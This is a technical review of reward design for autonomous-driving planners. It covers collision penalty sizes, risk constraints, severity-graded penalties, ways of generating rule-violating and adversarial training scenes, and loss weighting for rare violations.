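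Despite these results, the trained planners can drive with few collisions. Gigaflow used a reward similar to that of Sisask and colleagues, and its planners drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. The planners of Cornelisse and colleagues, trained with 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving as a guide, had at-fault collisions in 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of scenarios with replayed human traffic. Even a small penalty is enough when a skilled planner can avoid a collision with almost no loss of progress, but the size of the penalty matters when driving safely takes more time, as it does behind the van.

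### What a large penalty does to learning

Take the crash value of −8 million and a planner that crashes once in 80,000 trips. Its average return is about zero, since the crashes cancel out the 100 points per completed trip. The standard deviation of the return is

8,000,100 × √(1/80,000) ≈ 28,000

Estimating the average with a standard error of 10 points requires (28,000/10)², or about 8 million, trips. Those trips would contain around 100 crashes. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 per cent, which is enough to move the average by 10 points.

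With a crash value of −200 and the same crash rate, the standard deviation would be about 1, and a single trip would give an accurate enough estimate, but only because crashes would hardly affect the average.

In a reward model fitted by regression, a large penalty also makes rare collisions dominate the loss. They barely change it when scores lie between 0 and 0.9, but with a penalty of 8 million, predicting an ordinary return for the one crash adds as much to the squared error as a 28,000-point error on every other trip. An excellent trip and a mediocre one differ by less than 100 points, so learning to tell them apart barely reduces the loss. Dividing all the targets by 8 million doesn't help, because a completed trip would then be worth 0.0000125.

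The developer could instead train a model to predict the probability of a crash, q, and then calculate the expected return as 100(1 − q) − 8,000,000q. This keeps the penalty out of the regression, but an error of only 0.0001 in q changes the expected return by 800 points, the value of eight completed trips.

### Whether a large penalty stops the car from moving

Early in training, a planner crashes often. If the penalty is large, staying parked scores better than driving, so the planner may learn to stay parked and never improve. Jaeger and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the final penalty small. With a crash value of −8 million, even a planner that crashes once in 1,000 trips would average about −7,900 points per trip.

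Knox and colleagues reply that the highest penalty that still leaves driving worthwhile depends on the planner's current skill. If a completed trip is worth 100, a planner that crashes on one trip in ten does as well by staying parked when a crash is worth −900. The break-even value is −99,900 for a planner that crashes once in 1,000 trips, and about −8 million for one that crashes once in 80,000. A penalty small enough to keep a beginner driving is therefore far too small for a good driver. They recommend setting the true penalty according to the risk people would accept, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the planner improves. Lam and Meesena's results suggest that starting with a planner that already drives well would also help.

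The reply is a convincing argument, but Knox and colleagues left demonstrating it to future work. Jaeger and colleagues show that a small penalty can work well. Their planner beat two earlier ones by 42 and 57 points out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark. But they didn't compare penalty sizes, so the result doesn't show that a larger penalty would have failed.

Their experiments also show that a car can learn to stand still for reasons other than the collision penalty. They retrained Roach, an earlier planner whose reward includes terms for the right speed, position and heading. With larger training batches, the car stayed put on many routes because it still earned the points for position and heading. In other runs it sometimes waited at green lights. The right speed at a red light is zero, so waiting for the next red was an easy way to earn points. A developer whose planner won't move should check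 what a stationary car earns before reducing the collision penalty.

### Limits and priorities instead of a fixed penalty

A developer can set the acceptable risk directly and let training find the penalty. The planner then maximises its expected progress subject to the condition that its collision rate stays below a limit ε, such as one in 80,000 trips. A common method subtracts λ × (collision rate − ε) from the progress reward and updates λ as training goes on:

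λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured rate − ε))

The step size η controls how quickly λ changes. λ rises while the planner's collision rate is above the limit and falls while it is below. If the car stops moving, its collision rate is zero, so λ falls until driving becomes worthwhile again. This makes the car less likely to stay stopped permanently than it would be under a fixed penalty.

A risk limit is also easier to explain than a penalty of 8 million, but the crash rate is no easier to measure. By the rule of three, it takes 240,000 trips without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 80,000. If each update uses far fewer trips, the measured rate is nearly always zero, so λ falls gradually until a crash makes it jump. Once the planner meets the limit, the method does not train it to be any safer.

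Strict priority for safety passes the order test, but it would stop the car from ever passing the van, and it ranks parking above any drive. *Balancing Progress and Safety* notes that published rulebooks often rank progress last, and warns that a planner trained that way may learn never to move. It therefore gives progress the same rank as driving risk, above comfort and lane position. The reward weights the ranks by 1, β and β², with β below 1, and adds the terms, so enough progress can outweigh some risk.

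*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) ranks safety, progress and comfort more strictly with a reward automaton, a small state machine that keeps a separate running total for each goal. In an unsafe situation none of the totals should rise, and a collision divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. A model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a simplified model, can check that later rewards never make up for the loss. The guarantee covers only the simplified model, and the developer must still decide how much risk counts as unsafe.

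### Penalties that depend on the severity of the crash

A fixed collision penalty gives the car no reason to brake once a crash is unavoidable. Several rewards address this by increasing the penalty with the car's speed. The table compares a bump at 2 m/s (7 km/h) with a crash at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and assumes that 14 m/s is the car's top speed.

| Reward function | Penalty at speed v | At 2 m/s | At 14 m/s | Ratio |
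|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Balancing Progress and Safety* | 0.5 + 0.5v/v_max | 0.57 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Sisask and colleagues, C = 1 | 1 + 0.1v | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| LeTS-Drive | 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) | 4,500 | 196,500 | 44 |

The car's kinetic energy is 49 times as high at 14 m/s as at 2 m/s, so the LeTS-Drive formula follows the physics most closely. With the other two formulas, braking hard before an unavoidable crash reduces the penalty by at most about half. But a steep formula gives slow collisions a relatively small penalty, and a slow collision can still badly injure a pedestrian. The penalty therefore also needs to depend on who is hit. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* makes that distinction, but its penalty for hitting a pedestrian is only 1.5 times that for hitting a vehicle and doesn't depend on speed.

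All three formulas in the table use the car's own speed, so a car that creeps into the path of a fast lorry would get a small penalty for a very serious crash. The relative speed of the two vehicles would reflect the harm better, but using it would also penalise a stationary car that someone else hits, unless the rule accounts for fault.

There is little direct evidence that graded penalties make crashes milder. *Balancing Progress and Safety* reports 21 per cent fewer collisions on average than with earlier rewards, but its reward also penalises driving too close to other vehicles. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average collision speed of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest similar method. It used a vision-language model to assess danger during training, and collision rates stayed low even without the explicit collision penalty.

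An average collision speed can also be misleading, because many slow bumps lower it. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained by self-play collided at 1.95 m/s on average, compared with 5.27 m/s for the same design trained to imitate people. In the hardest tests, where other vehicles tried to cause collisions, the self-play planner often gave way and got stuck. It scored 21.6, while the imitation planner scored 32.5 and sometimes escaped by outrunning the attackers.

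## Producing trajectories that break the rules

If the recordings contain no violations, the developer has to produce some. Each example needs a trajectory that breaks a rule and a label that marks it as bad, and the two can come from different sources.

| Method | Source of the trajectory | Source of the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Human driving in other scenes | Rules applied to annotations | Few entries close to the boundary |
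| Planner's proposals | The planner | Rules applied to annotations | Fewer violations as the planner improves |
| Designed samples | The human path, shifted until it breaks a rule | Rules applied to annotations | Only the violations someone thought of |
| Simulated misbehaviour | A driving program with bad instructions | The simulator | Artificial images and traffic |
| Adversarial scenes | The planner, facing a hostile vehicle | A computed escape route | Scenes suited to one planner |
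| Crash videos | Real drivers | The kind of video | No measured positions |

### A fixed list of trajectories

The planner that won the 2024 NAVSIM contest learned about violations from careful driving. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew 700,000 four-second trajectories at random from nuPlan and grouped similar ones into clusters. The centre of each cluster became one entry in a fixed list, called a vocabulary. They tried vocabularies of 4,096 and 8,192 entries.

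People had driven something close to each trajectory without trouble, but in a different place. A left turn that is safe at a junction can hit a building on a straight street, and four seconds of steady driving at 5 m/s can hit the back of a stopped van.

Before training, software simulated every entry in every training scene and stored the sub-scores. A network that receives only camera and lidar (laser scanner) data then learned to predict them, with a separate output for each sub-score. Another output predicts how well each entry matches the human trajectory. The planner picks the entry with the highest value of

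w₁ log S_human + w₂ log S_NC + w₃ log S_DAC + w₄ log(5·S_TTC + 2·S_C + 5·S_EP)

where each S is a prediction. If w₁ is 0 and the other weights are 1, this is the logarithm of the PDM score plus a constant. Li and colleagues searched for better weights and typically arrived at 0.1 to 1 for w₂ and w₃ and 1 to 10 for w₄, which softens the gates. Suppose one candidate makes full progress but has a predicted drivable-area score of only 0.01, while waiting makes half the progress and stays on the road. Waiting wins clearly when w₃ and w₄ are both 1. When w₃ is 0.1 and w₄ is 10, the candidate that almost certainly leaves the road wins.

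With the longer list, imitation alone reached a PDM score of 80.9. Also predicting the sub-scores raised this to 83.0. Tuning the weights then raised it to 85.7, and adding progress to the predicted sub-scores raised it to 86.5. A version that predicted only the total PDM score reached 80.2, lower than imitation alone, which Li and colleagues attribute to the score's irregular distribution.

#### Longer lists

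In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Hydra-MDP with lists of different lengths. Lengthening the list from 1,024 to 16,384 entries raised the extended PDM score from 85.0 to 87.4, and each doubling added between 0.45 and 0.78 points. With 32,768 entries, training ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

Lengthening the list of trajectories is an inefficient way to get examples near the boundary. Even if trajectories differed only in how far forwards and sideways they end, halving the distance between neighbours would take four times as many. They also differ in curvature and timing, so the number needed is higher still.

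Sun and colleagues get around the memory limit by splitting each trajectory into a path and a speed profile. Combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles gives 262,144 trajectories, 32 times as many as the 8,192 in earlier lists. The model first scores paths and speed profiles separately and discards the unpromising ones. It then scores the remaining combinations as whole trajectories, because a path across a junction may be safe at one speed and cause a collision at another. The model reached an extended PDM score of 90.1 without generating any trajectories specific to the scene.

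#### Easy and hard violations

Most trajectories in a long list are obviously bad, so the model learns little from them about narrow violations. *DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined how good the best trajectory was among a scorer's top choices.

| Choices considered | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | PDM score of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 91.9 |
| Top 4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 94.5 |
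| Top 16 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 96.1 |
| Top 256 | 100 | 100 | 98.7 |

The scorer reliably discards clearly bad trajectories and makes its mistakes among the last few hundred candidates. Yao and colleagues add another stage that rescores only the top candidates and is trained only on them. They also soften the yes-or-no labels by moving them a limited distance towards the predictions of a slowly updated copy of the model. This makes training more stable, but it also gives partial credit to trajectories that narrowly break a rule.

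A scorer trained on a fixed list of trajectories can judge ones that aren't on it. In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer called GTRS on a list of 16,384 trajectories and let it choose among 100 new ones from a separate generator. It scored 36.7 on a harder NAVSIM test, while choosing at random from such proposals scored 25.6. Randomly leaving out half of the list at each training step raised the score from 42.0 to 43.4 when the scorer chose from a mixture of listed and new trajectories. The generator had learned from human driving too, so the new trajectories probably differed from the listed ones only in their details.

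### The planner's own proposals

A planner that proposes several trajectories per scene also proposes some bad ones. Of MeanFuser's proposals, 8.4 per cent fail the collision rule and 8.9 per cent leave the drivable area. For DiffusionDrive, the shares are 16.6 and 15.8 per cent. MeanFuser makes eight proposals per scene and DiffusionDrive makes 20, so NAVSIM's 103,000 training scenes yield roughly 69,000 collisions from MeanFuser and 340,000 from DiffusionDrive.

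The rules label these proposals the same way they label a fixed list. The main advantage of using them is that they contain the mistakes the scorer will have to catch. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues that reported these failure rates, a scorer trained only on the planner's proposals raised the extended PDM score from 88.3 to 89.7 for DiffusionDrive and from 89.5 to 90.1 for MeanFuser, without changes to either planner.

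Such a scorer works best with the planner it was trained with. Rao and colleagues' planner proposes 64 trajectories and then refines them, using a separate scorer for each stage. On the initial proposals, the first-stage scorer's choices averaged 94.4 and the second-stage scorer's averaged 93.9. On the refined trajectories, the first-stage scorer's choices averaged 93.5 and the second-stage scorer's averaged 94.7. A developer who changes the planner should therefore retrain the scorer, even if the new planner's proposals are better.

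### Designed samples near the boundary

A developer can construct a narrow mistake from a good trajectory instead of waiting for the planner to make one. ChauffeurNet, a planner published in 2019, learned from recorded paths that its developers had disturbed to teach it to recover. The disturbed paths included synthetic collisions and departures from the road. Li and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet as a precedent and use the same idea to train a scorer.

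Their method starts from the path that the human driver took and has five steps:

1. Measure the driver's margin. Sideways, this is the distance from the car's corners to the edge of the drivable area. Forwards, it is the gap to the vehicle ahead. A negative margin is a violation.
2. Give each of the eight points on the path a weight, u²(3 − 2u), where u is the distance along the path divided by ten metres, up to a maximum of 1. The weight grows smoothly from 0 at the car to 1 after ten metres.
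3. Shift each point by its weight times a displacement δ, either sideways towards the edge or forwards along the path.
4. Set four target margins, one that is still safe and three violations of increasing size.
5. For each target, find the smallest δ that reaches it once NAVSIM's simulated car has driven the shifted path.

For the driver who stops two metres behind the van, the forward targets are a gap of 0.5 metres and overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre. The last point of the path has a weight of 1, so δ has to be about 1.5, 2.2, 2.6 and 3 metres respectively.

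The sideways targets depend on the driver's margin. If the driver keeps two metres from the kerb, the generated trajectories include a safe sample with 0.6 metres to spare and violations that cross the kerb by 0.2, 0.5 and 1 metre. Lower limits stop the violations from becoming so small that the simulated car smooths them away, and upper limits stop them from becoming too easy.

The method also limits δ to how much longer the planner's longest proposal is than the human path, and skips the scene if that difference is under half a metre. Scenes where the driver went at least as far as every proposal therefore contribute no samples. The limit keeps the samples similar to what the planner could propose.

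#### Gains and costs

Li and colleagues compared about 437,000 designed samples with an equal number of random ones. They trained every version three times.

| | Planner's proposals only | With random samples | With designed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, extended PDM score | 89.71 | 89.72 | 90.05 |
| DiffusionDrive, drivable area | 97.52 | 97.54 | 97.70 |
| MeanFuser, extended PDM score | 90.12 | 90.22 | 90.41 |
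| MeanFuser, drivable area | 97.95 | 97.98 | 98.27 |

The reported gains over the plain scorer are 0.4 and 0.3 points, but the table gives 0.34 and 0.29, because the 0.4 comes from subtracting rounded scores. Random samples account for almost none of the gain for DiffusionDrive and about a third of it for MeanFuser, so the position of the samples matters more than their number.

The gains are larger than the variation between training runs, but they are small. For MeanFuser, the share of the 12,146 test scenes in which the chosen trajectory broke the collision or drivable-area rule fell from 3.70 to 3.35 per cent, or from about 449 scenes to 407. Nearly all of that drop came from fewer drivable-area failures. If the scorer always picked the best proposal, the extended PDM score would be 94.3, and the designed samples closed only about 7 per cent of the gap to that score.

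The scorer also became slightly more cautious. Progress fell from 88.15 to 87.96 for DiffusionDrive and from 88.68 to 88.65 for MeanFuser, and lane keeping fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points. These small losses are worth accepting if the avoided violations are real.

Neither shift is designed to produce the collision in the van example. The sideways shift moves a trajectory toward the edge of the drivable area, and the forward shift moves it toward the vehicle ahead, so a sample clips the van's side while passing only by chance. The same steps should work with the side clearance as the margin. Producing red-light violations would need a different margin, such as the distance to the stop line.

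#### Evidence against adding more failures

Rao and colleagues also bend the human path, but they move its end point in many directions and keep 3,072 versions per scene. In real scenes, 49 per cent of these versions score 100 and 34 per cent score 0. Training the scorer on a sample of these versions, including failures, lowered the average PDM score of the chosen trajectory from 94.53 to 94.42. The share of choices that scored 0 rose from 2.03 to 2.15 per cent.

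Each version had only one training run, so a difference of this size could be chance. The scorer was also already receiving fresh labels for all 64 of the planner's proposals in each scene. Still, the result agrees with the random-sample control. Once the training pool contains many violations, adding more seems to help only if the new ones lie close to the boundary.

### Simulated misbehaviour

In a simulator, a developer can make the car drive badly. In *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to build a data set called COCA. It contains drives by an expert program and counterfactual versions in which the car follows a different command (left, right or straight on) or doesn't brake.

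Çakar and colleagues used these drives to train RELACS, a reward model that takes a short video and outputs a score. It predicts the penalty for infractions, the distance covered and the value of the situation. They then tested it on real driving videos from YouTube and compared its scores with those from Vista and VIPER, two methods that reward a video for being predictable.

| YouTube videos | RELACS | Vista | VIPER |
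|---|---|---|---|
| Expert driving | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Near crash | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Crash | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The methods based on predictability hardly distinguish a crash from good driving. This makes sense, because a car heading straight for a wall is easier to predict than a safe drive through a busy junction. RELACS ranks good driving above crashes on average, even though it learned from simulated images.

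The RELACS scores of the three groups of videos overlap somewhat, which the averages don't show. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the score and the kind of video is 0.55. If the three groups were equally large, the model would have ordered between 84 and 91 per cent of pairs from different groups correctly, depending on how the formula treats ties.

A score of 0.54 is also high for a crash. Suppose waiting behind the van scored 0.8 and a successful pass 0.92. If a crash scored 0, a planner trained on these scores would try to pass whenever the risk of a crash was below 13 per cent. If a crash scored 0.54, that threshold would rise to 32 per cent.

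The difference between simulated and real images may explain part of this, but the same compression occurs inside the simulator. On COCA's own test set, drives with a true score below 0.2 received an average predicted score of 0.37. Adding real crashes to the training data might therefore not be enough to fix the compression.

### Recorded crash videos

Training on real crash videos would avoid the simulator's artificial images and traffic. RELACS uses such videos only for testing, and several problems make them harder to train on.

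A dashboard video contains no map or measured positions, so the NAVSIM rules can't label it. Someone has to judge from the images what happened, and "crash" is a poor label for a driver who was hit from behind. The videos also tend to show the impact, so a model could learn to recognise a shaking camera or a bonnet against another car. Those cues are useless for scoring a plan that nobody has driven yet. Cutting each video a second or two before the impact would remove them.

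Each video also shows the crash but not a trajectory that would have avoided it. The developer could pair it with a video of a near crash in a similar situation, but the two scenes would differ in other ways. People upload crashes because they are dramatic, so minor collisions, such as scraping a parked van, probably make up a smaller share of crashes in these videos than on the road.

A test fleet's crash recordings would include positions from the car's sensors, but as the earlier counts showed, even very large fleets record few crashes. For most developers, crash videos are therefore more useful for checking a reward model than for training one.

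### Scenes built to make a planner fail

The methods so far change what the car does. Adversarial methods instead change how another road user moves, so that the planner crashes. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) builds such scenes for two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

They first examined why the planners crash in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with photorealistic images. In about 96 per cent of the collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle but still chose a bad trajectory, so better detection would have prevented few of these crashes.

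Finding an attack requires predicting how the planner would respond to each change in the attacker's motion. Rendering the camera images for a single scene takes about 1.4 hours on one graphics processor, so rendering every attempt is impractical. Seyam and colleagues therefore copied the part of the planner that makes decisions and added a small network that feeds it positions instead of images. The software then adjusts the attacker's steering and acceleration until the attacker's path meets the planner's. It keeps attacks with different timings and angles to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly.

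The label comes from a separate calculation, which holds the attacker's movement fixed and searches for a trajectory that stays on the road and clears the attacker by at least four metres, allowing one second to react. Seyam and colleagues discarded the attacks that had no such trajectory, about 15 per cent of the total. A reward model could still learn from those scenes, because it has to rank a slow collision above a fast one.

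They rendered 50 scenes for each planner and trained it to follow the escapes, with ordinary driving mixed into the training data. For comparison, they also tried 50 scenes of other kinds.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive collision rate | DiffusionDrive collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from a disturbed path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted obstacles and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
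| Close passes not aimed at a planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks on the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks on this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

These are large improvements from 50 scenes, and the collision rate on ordinary nuScenes driving barely changed. Targeting the right planner mattered most for DiffusionDrive, whose attackers mainly cut in from the side. Its result is also less certain, because the standard deviation over three training runs was 4.6 points.

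The choice of escape seems to matter less. On the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 30.8 per cent with the computed escapes and 33.1 per cent with braking as hard as possible. The difference may be small because the test has only one attacker and no cross traffic. A reward model that learned to always score braking highest would do badly when a lorry is close behind.

The study trained planners and didn't test a reward model, but a reward model could learn from both the safe escape in each scene and the crashes in many of them. Unmodified SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes, and unmodified DiffusionDrive did so in 26 of its scenes. The scenes include no attacks by pedestrians or cyclists, so they don't cover some of the most serious infractions.

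#### Attackers that keep up with the planner

Because a planner's weaknesses shift as it improves, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* updates the attacker during training. Its method, ADV-0, aims to choose attacks with probability

P(attack) ∝ P₀(attack) × exp(−J/T)

where P₀ is the attack's probability under a model of ordinary traffic, J is the planner's return and T controls how strongly the method favours the worst attacks. P₀ keeps the attacks plausible. A very small T made training worse, probably because the attacks overwhelmed the planner before it had learned to cope with milder ones.

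Because ADV-0's attacks are designed to lower the planner's total return, they also expose failures other than collisions, such as stalling at a junction. Training with ADV-0 reduced one planner's crash rate under these attacks from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent and another's from 39.6 to 30.5 per cent, but both drove less efficiently afterwards.

### Real images and artificial ones

Fixed lists, planner proposals and designed samples all pair an imaginary trajectory with real camera images, so the scorer doesn't have to handle artificial ones. But the images always come from a car that someone has driven well up to that moment, so they never show the view from halfway over the kerb or from three metres behind a van at full speed.

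Rendered scenes can show these views, but with blurring and distortion. NAVSIM's harder test contains both real scenes and rendered continuations, so comparing scores on the two gives some indication of how much these flaws matter. The best GTRS entry, which combined six scorers, had a collision score of 98.9 on the real scenes and 92.3 on the rendered ones, and its drivable-area score fell from 99.3 to 93.3. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed uses the true positions of everything and no images, but its collision score also fell, from 94.4 to 88.1, and its drivable-area score fell from 98.8 to 90.6. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder situations rather than poor images.

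When Rao and colleagues added about 129,000 rendered scenes to their planner's training data, its collision score on the rendered continuations rose from 89.7 to 94.4, while its score on the real scenes stayed at about 99. This result doesn't show whether the planner learned to recover from bad positions or became used to rendered images.

Seyam and colleagues trained with images from one renderer and tested with images from another, so the adversarial results don't depend on a single renderer, but both sets of images were artificial. ADV-0 comes closer to real danger by testing on risky situations from recorded traffic, replayed in a simulator without camera images. When the other traffic could react, near misses occurred in 63 per cent of these situations after training with ADV-0, compared with 90 per cent after training on ordinary recordings. This supports the idea that artificial attacks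 can prepare a planner for natural dangers, but none of these studies tested a car on the road.

### What a scorer learns from rule-made labels

A scorer trained on labels from a formula learns to predict the formula's average output over cases the scorer can't distinguish. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 violations, the formula misses 50 of them, and the scorer recognises 95 per cent of the rest. The scorer then misses about 98, the formula's 50 plus about 48 others. Better training can reduce that to 50, but no further unless the formula's mistakes are random enough to average out.

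The scorer can work without annotations. On a real road, the alternative is to apply the rule to what the car detects. Hydra-MDP tried this with an imitation planner, and the planner's PDM score rose only from 79.7 to 79.9. Learning to predict the sub-scores directly from the sensor data raised it to 82.6. Detection errors probably explain the difference, so a better detector might narrow it.

ADV-0 needs a quick estimate of how well the planner would do against each attack. A geometric formula gave better training results than a learned reward model, and it agreed with full simulation on which of two attacks was worse in 80 per cent of cases. The formula may be the better choice when exact positions are available, as in a simulator.

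The scorer also learns the rule's flaws. The labels for Hydra-MDP left out the driving direction rule because of an implementation problem, so the scorer had no output for driving on the wrong side of the road. False collisions with replayed traffic also teach the scorer that passing is more dangerous than it is.

Some labels depend on information that the scorer doesn't have. Under the extended PDM score, passing the van at 6 m/s scores 0 if the recorded driver waited, but the penalty is waived and the score is 1 if that driver did the same. Suppose the labels include this waiver and half of the drivers in such scenes passed. The scorer can't distinguish those scenes from the others, so its best prediction for passing is about 0.5. Waiting always scores 0.84, so the planner will wait every time.

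Producing more violations can make the reward model worse if the scoring rule does not penalise them. Data from careful driving provides little evidence about whether running a red light is acceptable. A list of 8,192 trajectories contains many that cross the stop line on red, and the first PDM score, which ignores traffic lights, gives them the maximum score if they have no other faults. This teaches the model that running a red light is acceptable. In Hydra-MDP, only the term for matching the human driver counteracts this, and its weight is at most 0.1. Before adding thousands of examples of a violation, the developer should check that the rule penalises it.

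## Training on few violations and handling unfamiliar cases

Once the training set contains some violations, the developer has to decide what the model should predict and how heavily to weight each violation. Situations unlike any in the training set are a separate problem, because reweighting existing examples cannot supply the missing ones.

### One total score or separate sub-scores

A model can predict the total score directly, or it can predict each sub-score and combine them with the benchmark's formula. Both methods would give the same total if their predictions were perfect, but training differs because a model of the total score has to capture progress, comfort and violations in one number.

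If 0.2 per cent of the trajectories in a pool run a red light, a model that predicts the total score gains from recognising these violations only if its other errors, including those in predicting progress and comfort, stay below 0.04, as calculated earlier. A separate traffic-light output avoids those errors because the correct value for the other 99.8 per cent of trajectories is always 1. Under the formula, if the predicted traffic-light sub-score is 0.05, the total can't exceed 0.05, however much progress the car makes.

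*Driving on Registers* tested both versions in the same planner, which reached a PDM score of 90.0 with six sub-score outputs and 88.2 with a single output for the total. Li and colleagues found a slightly larger gap with Hydra-MDP, and most of the benefit came from the planner staying on the road. It lost 8.3 points on the drivable-area sub-score with separate outputs and 11.1 with a single output, while the collision sub-score differed by 0.4 points.

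Separating the scorer from the planner's trajectory generator mattered even more in *Driving on Registers*. A single shared network scored 84.7. Separate networks scored 86.8, and blocking the scorer's gradient from reaching the trajectory generator raised this to 90.0. In their 2026 study of designed samples, Li and colleagues go further and train nine networks that share no parameters, one for each part of the extended PDM score. Each network skips scenes where its rule doesn't apply.

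In *HMAD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train outputs for collisions, drivable area and comfort, but choose the trajectory using a further output that predicts the extended PDM score directly, rather than combining the parts by formula. They didn't compare the two methods, so their results don't show which is better.

The formula is less accurate when the predictions are uncertain, because multiplying two gates treats their failures as independent. Suppose a path gives the car a 30 per cent chance of sliding off the road into a wall, which would break both the collision and the drivable-area rules. The two predictions are 0.7 each and their product is 0.49, although the chance of a clean drive is 0.7. This error is on the cautious side and is usually acceptable.

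### Giving violations more weight

Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 is a violation, and the model currently predicts a 1 per cent chance of a violation for every trajectory. Under cross-entropy, each trajectory's gradient with respect to the logit (the model's output before conversion to a probability) is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The gradients of the 999 ordinary trajectories sum to 9.99, which lowers the prediction, while the violation's gradient is −0.99, which raises it.

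Class weighting multiplies the loss on each violation by a number w:

L = −[w·y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The gradient becomes w(p − 1) for a violation and remains p for an ordinary trajectory. A common choice for the weight w is the ratio of ordinary trajectories to violations, which is 999 here.

Oversampling shows the model each violation w times instead. The average gradient is the same as with class weighting, but the training steps are more even. With class weighting and batches of 100 trajectories, about nine batches in ten contain no violation, and the gradient is very large in the rest. With oversampling, every batch contains about 50 violations.

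Focal loss shrinks the contribution of examples that the model already gets right. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, define it as

L = −(1 − p_t)^γ log p_t

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the loss on an example with p_t = 0.9 is 100 times smaller than before. The size of the gradient is

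(1 − p_t)^γ × (1 − p_t − γ p_t log p_t)

| Method | Total push from 999 ordinary trajectories | Push from one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10 | 0.99 |
| Class weighting, w = 999 | 10 | 989 |
| Oversampling, 999 copies | 10 | 989 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.003 | 1.06 |

Lin and colleagues developed focal loss for finding objects in photographs, where perhaps one candidate location in 1,000 contains an object. It raised average precision, a measure that reflects both missed objects and false detections, from 31.1 to 34.0. In another comparison, it reached 36.0, while a method that trains only on the examples with the highest loss reached 32.8. They also recommend starting with a low predicted probability for the rare class, such as 0.01. A model that starts at 0.5 can become unstable because the common class dominates the first training steps.

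The 2026 study by Li and colleagues uses focal loss with γ = 2 for every part of the score except progress. Its formula is p_t = py + (1 − p)(1 − y), where p is the prediction and y is the label. This works for labels of 0 and 1, but if a label is 0.5, p_t is always 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from that label. The benchmark gives 0.5 for hitting a static object and for driving a few metres in the oncoming lane. A developer who uses this formula should convert those labels to 0 or 1 before training.

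Focal loss is also risky when labels are wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that it does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers. Suppose an annotation error marks a safe trajectory as a violation, and the model correctly gives it a 1 per cent chance of being one. Under cross-entropy, this example's gradient is as large as those of 99 ordinary trajectories combined, but under focal loss it is as large as those of about 350,000. nuPlan's inferred traffic lights and the false collisions with replayed traffic produce such errors, so the developer should manually inspect the examples with the highest loss.

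Wang and colleagues oversampled whole scenes instead of violations, tripling the number of unprotected turns, sharp curves, junctions with blocked views and lane departures. Compared with a version trained without the extra copies, the collision sub-score rose from 89.9 to 98.7 and the drivable-area sub-score from 80.7 to 91.4. Progress fell from 83.2 to 64.9, which suggests that the planner became more cautious everywhere. The extended PDM score still rose from 59.0 to 65.9, but *Driving on Registers* reports that this test set has only seven scenes, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

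### Correcting the probabilities

Suppose half of the training examples are violations, although only one trajectory in 1,000 breaks a rule in practice. Resampling changes how many violations the model sees but not what they look like. By Bayes' rule, it therefore multiplies the odds of a violation, p/(1 − p), by the same factor for every trajectory. Here the overall odds rose from 1/999 to 1, so the factor is 999, and the correction is

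true odds = model odds / 999

An output of 0.9 means odds of 9. Dividing by 999 gives odds of about 0.009, or a probability of about 0.9 per cent. Class weighting with w = 999 needs the same correction.

This correction doesn't change which trajectory has the highest predicted risk, but it does change how the planner weighs risk against progress. Under the PDM score, trying to pass the van is worthwhile when the risk of a collision is below 21 per cent. With uncorrected outputs, the planner would wait at any true risk above 0.027 per cent. This is equivalent to making a collision 999 times worse relative to waiting. A developer may well want a larger penalty for collisions, but its size shouldn't depend on the number of violations in the training set.

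The true rate in the formula is the violation rate among the proposals that the scorer will score. For MeanFuser, 8.4 per cent of proposals fail the collision rule. If the developer trained the scorer on data in which half the examples were violations, an output of 0.9 would correspond to a 45 per cent probability of a violation for that planner. The correction would have to be recalculated for a new planner with fewer violations.

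The correction also assumes that the violations in the training set are a random sample of those that occur. Examples designed to lie near the boundary don't meet this condition. The developer can instead fit the relation between the model's outputs and actual violations on separate data with the natural mix of trajectories, but if one trajectory in 1,000 contains a violation, collecting 100 violations takes 100,000 trajectories.

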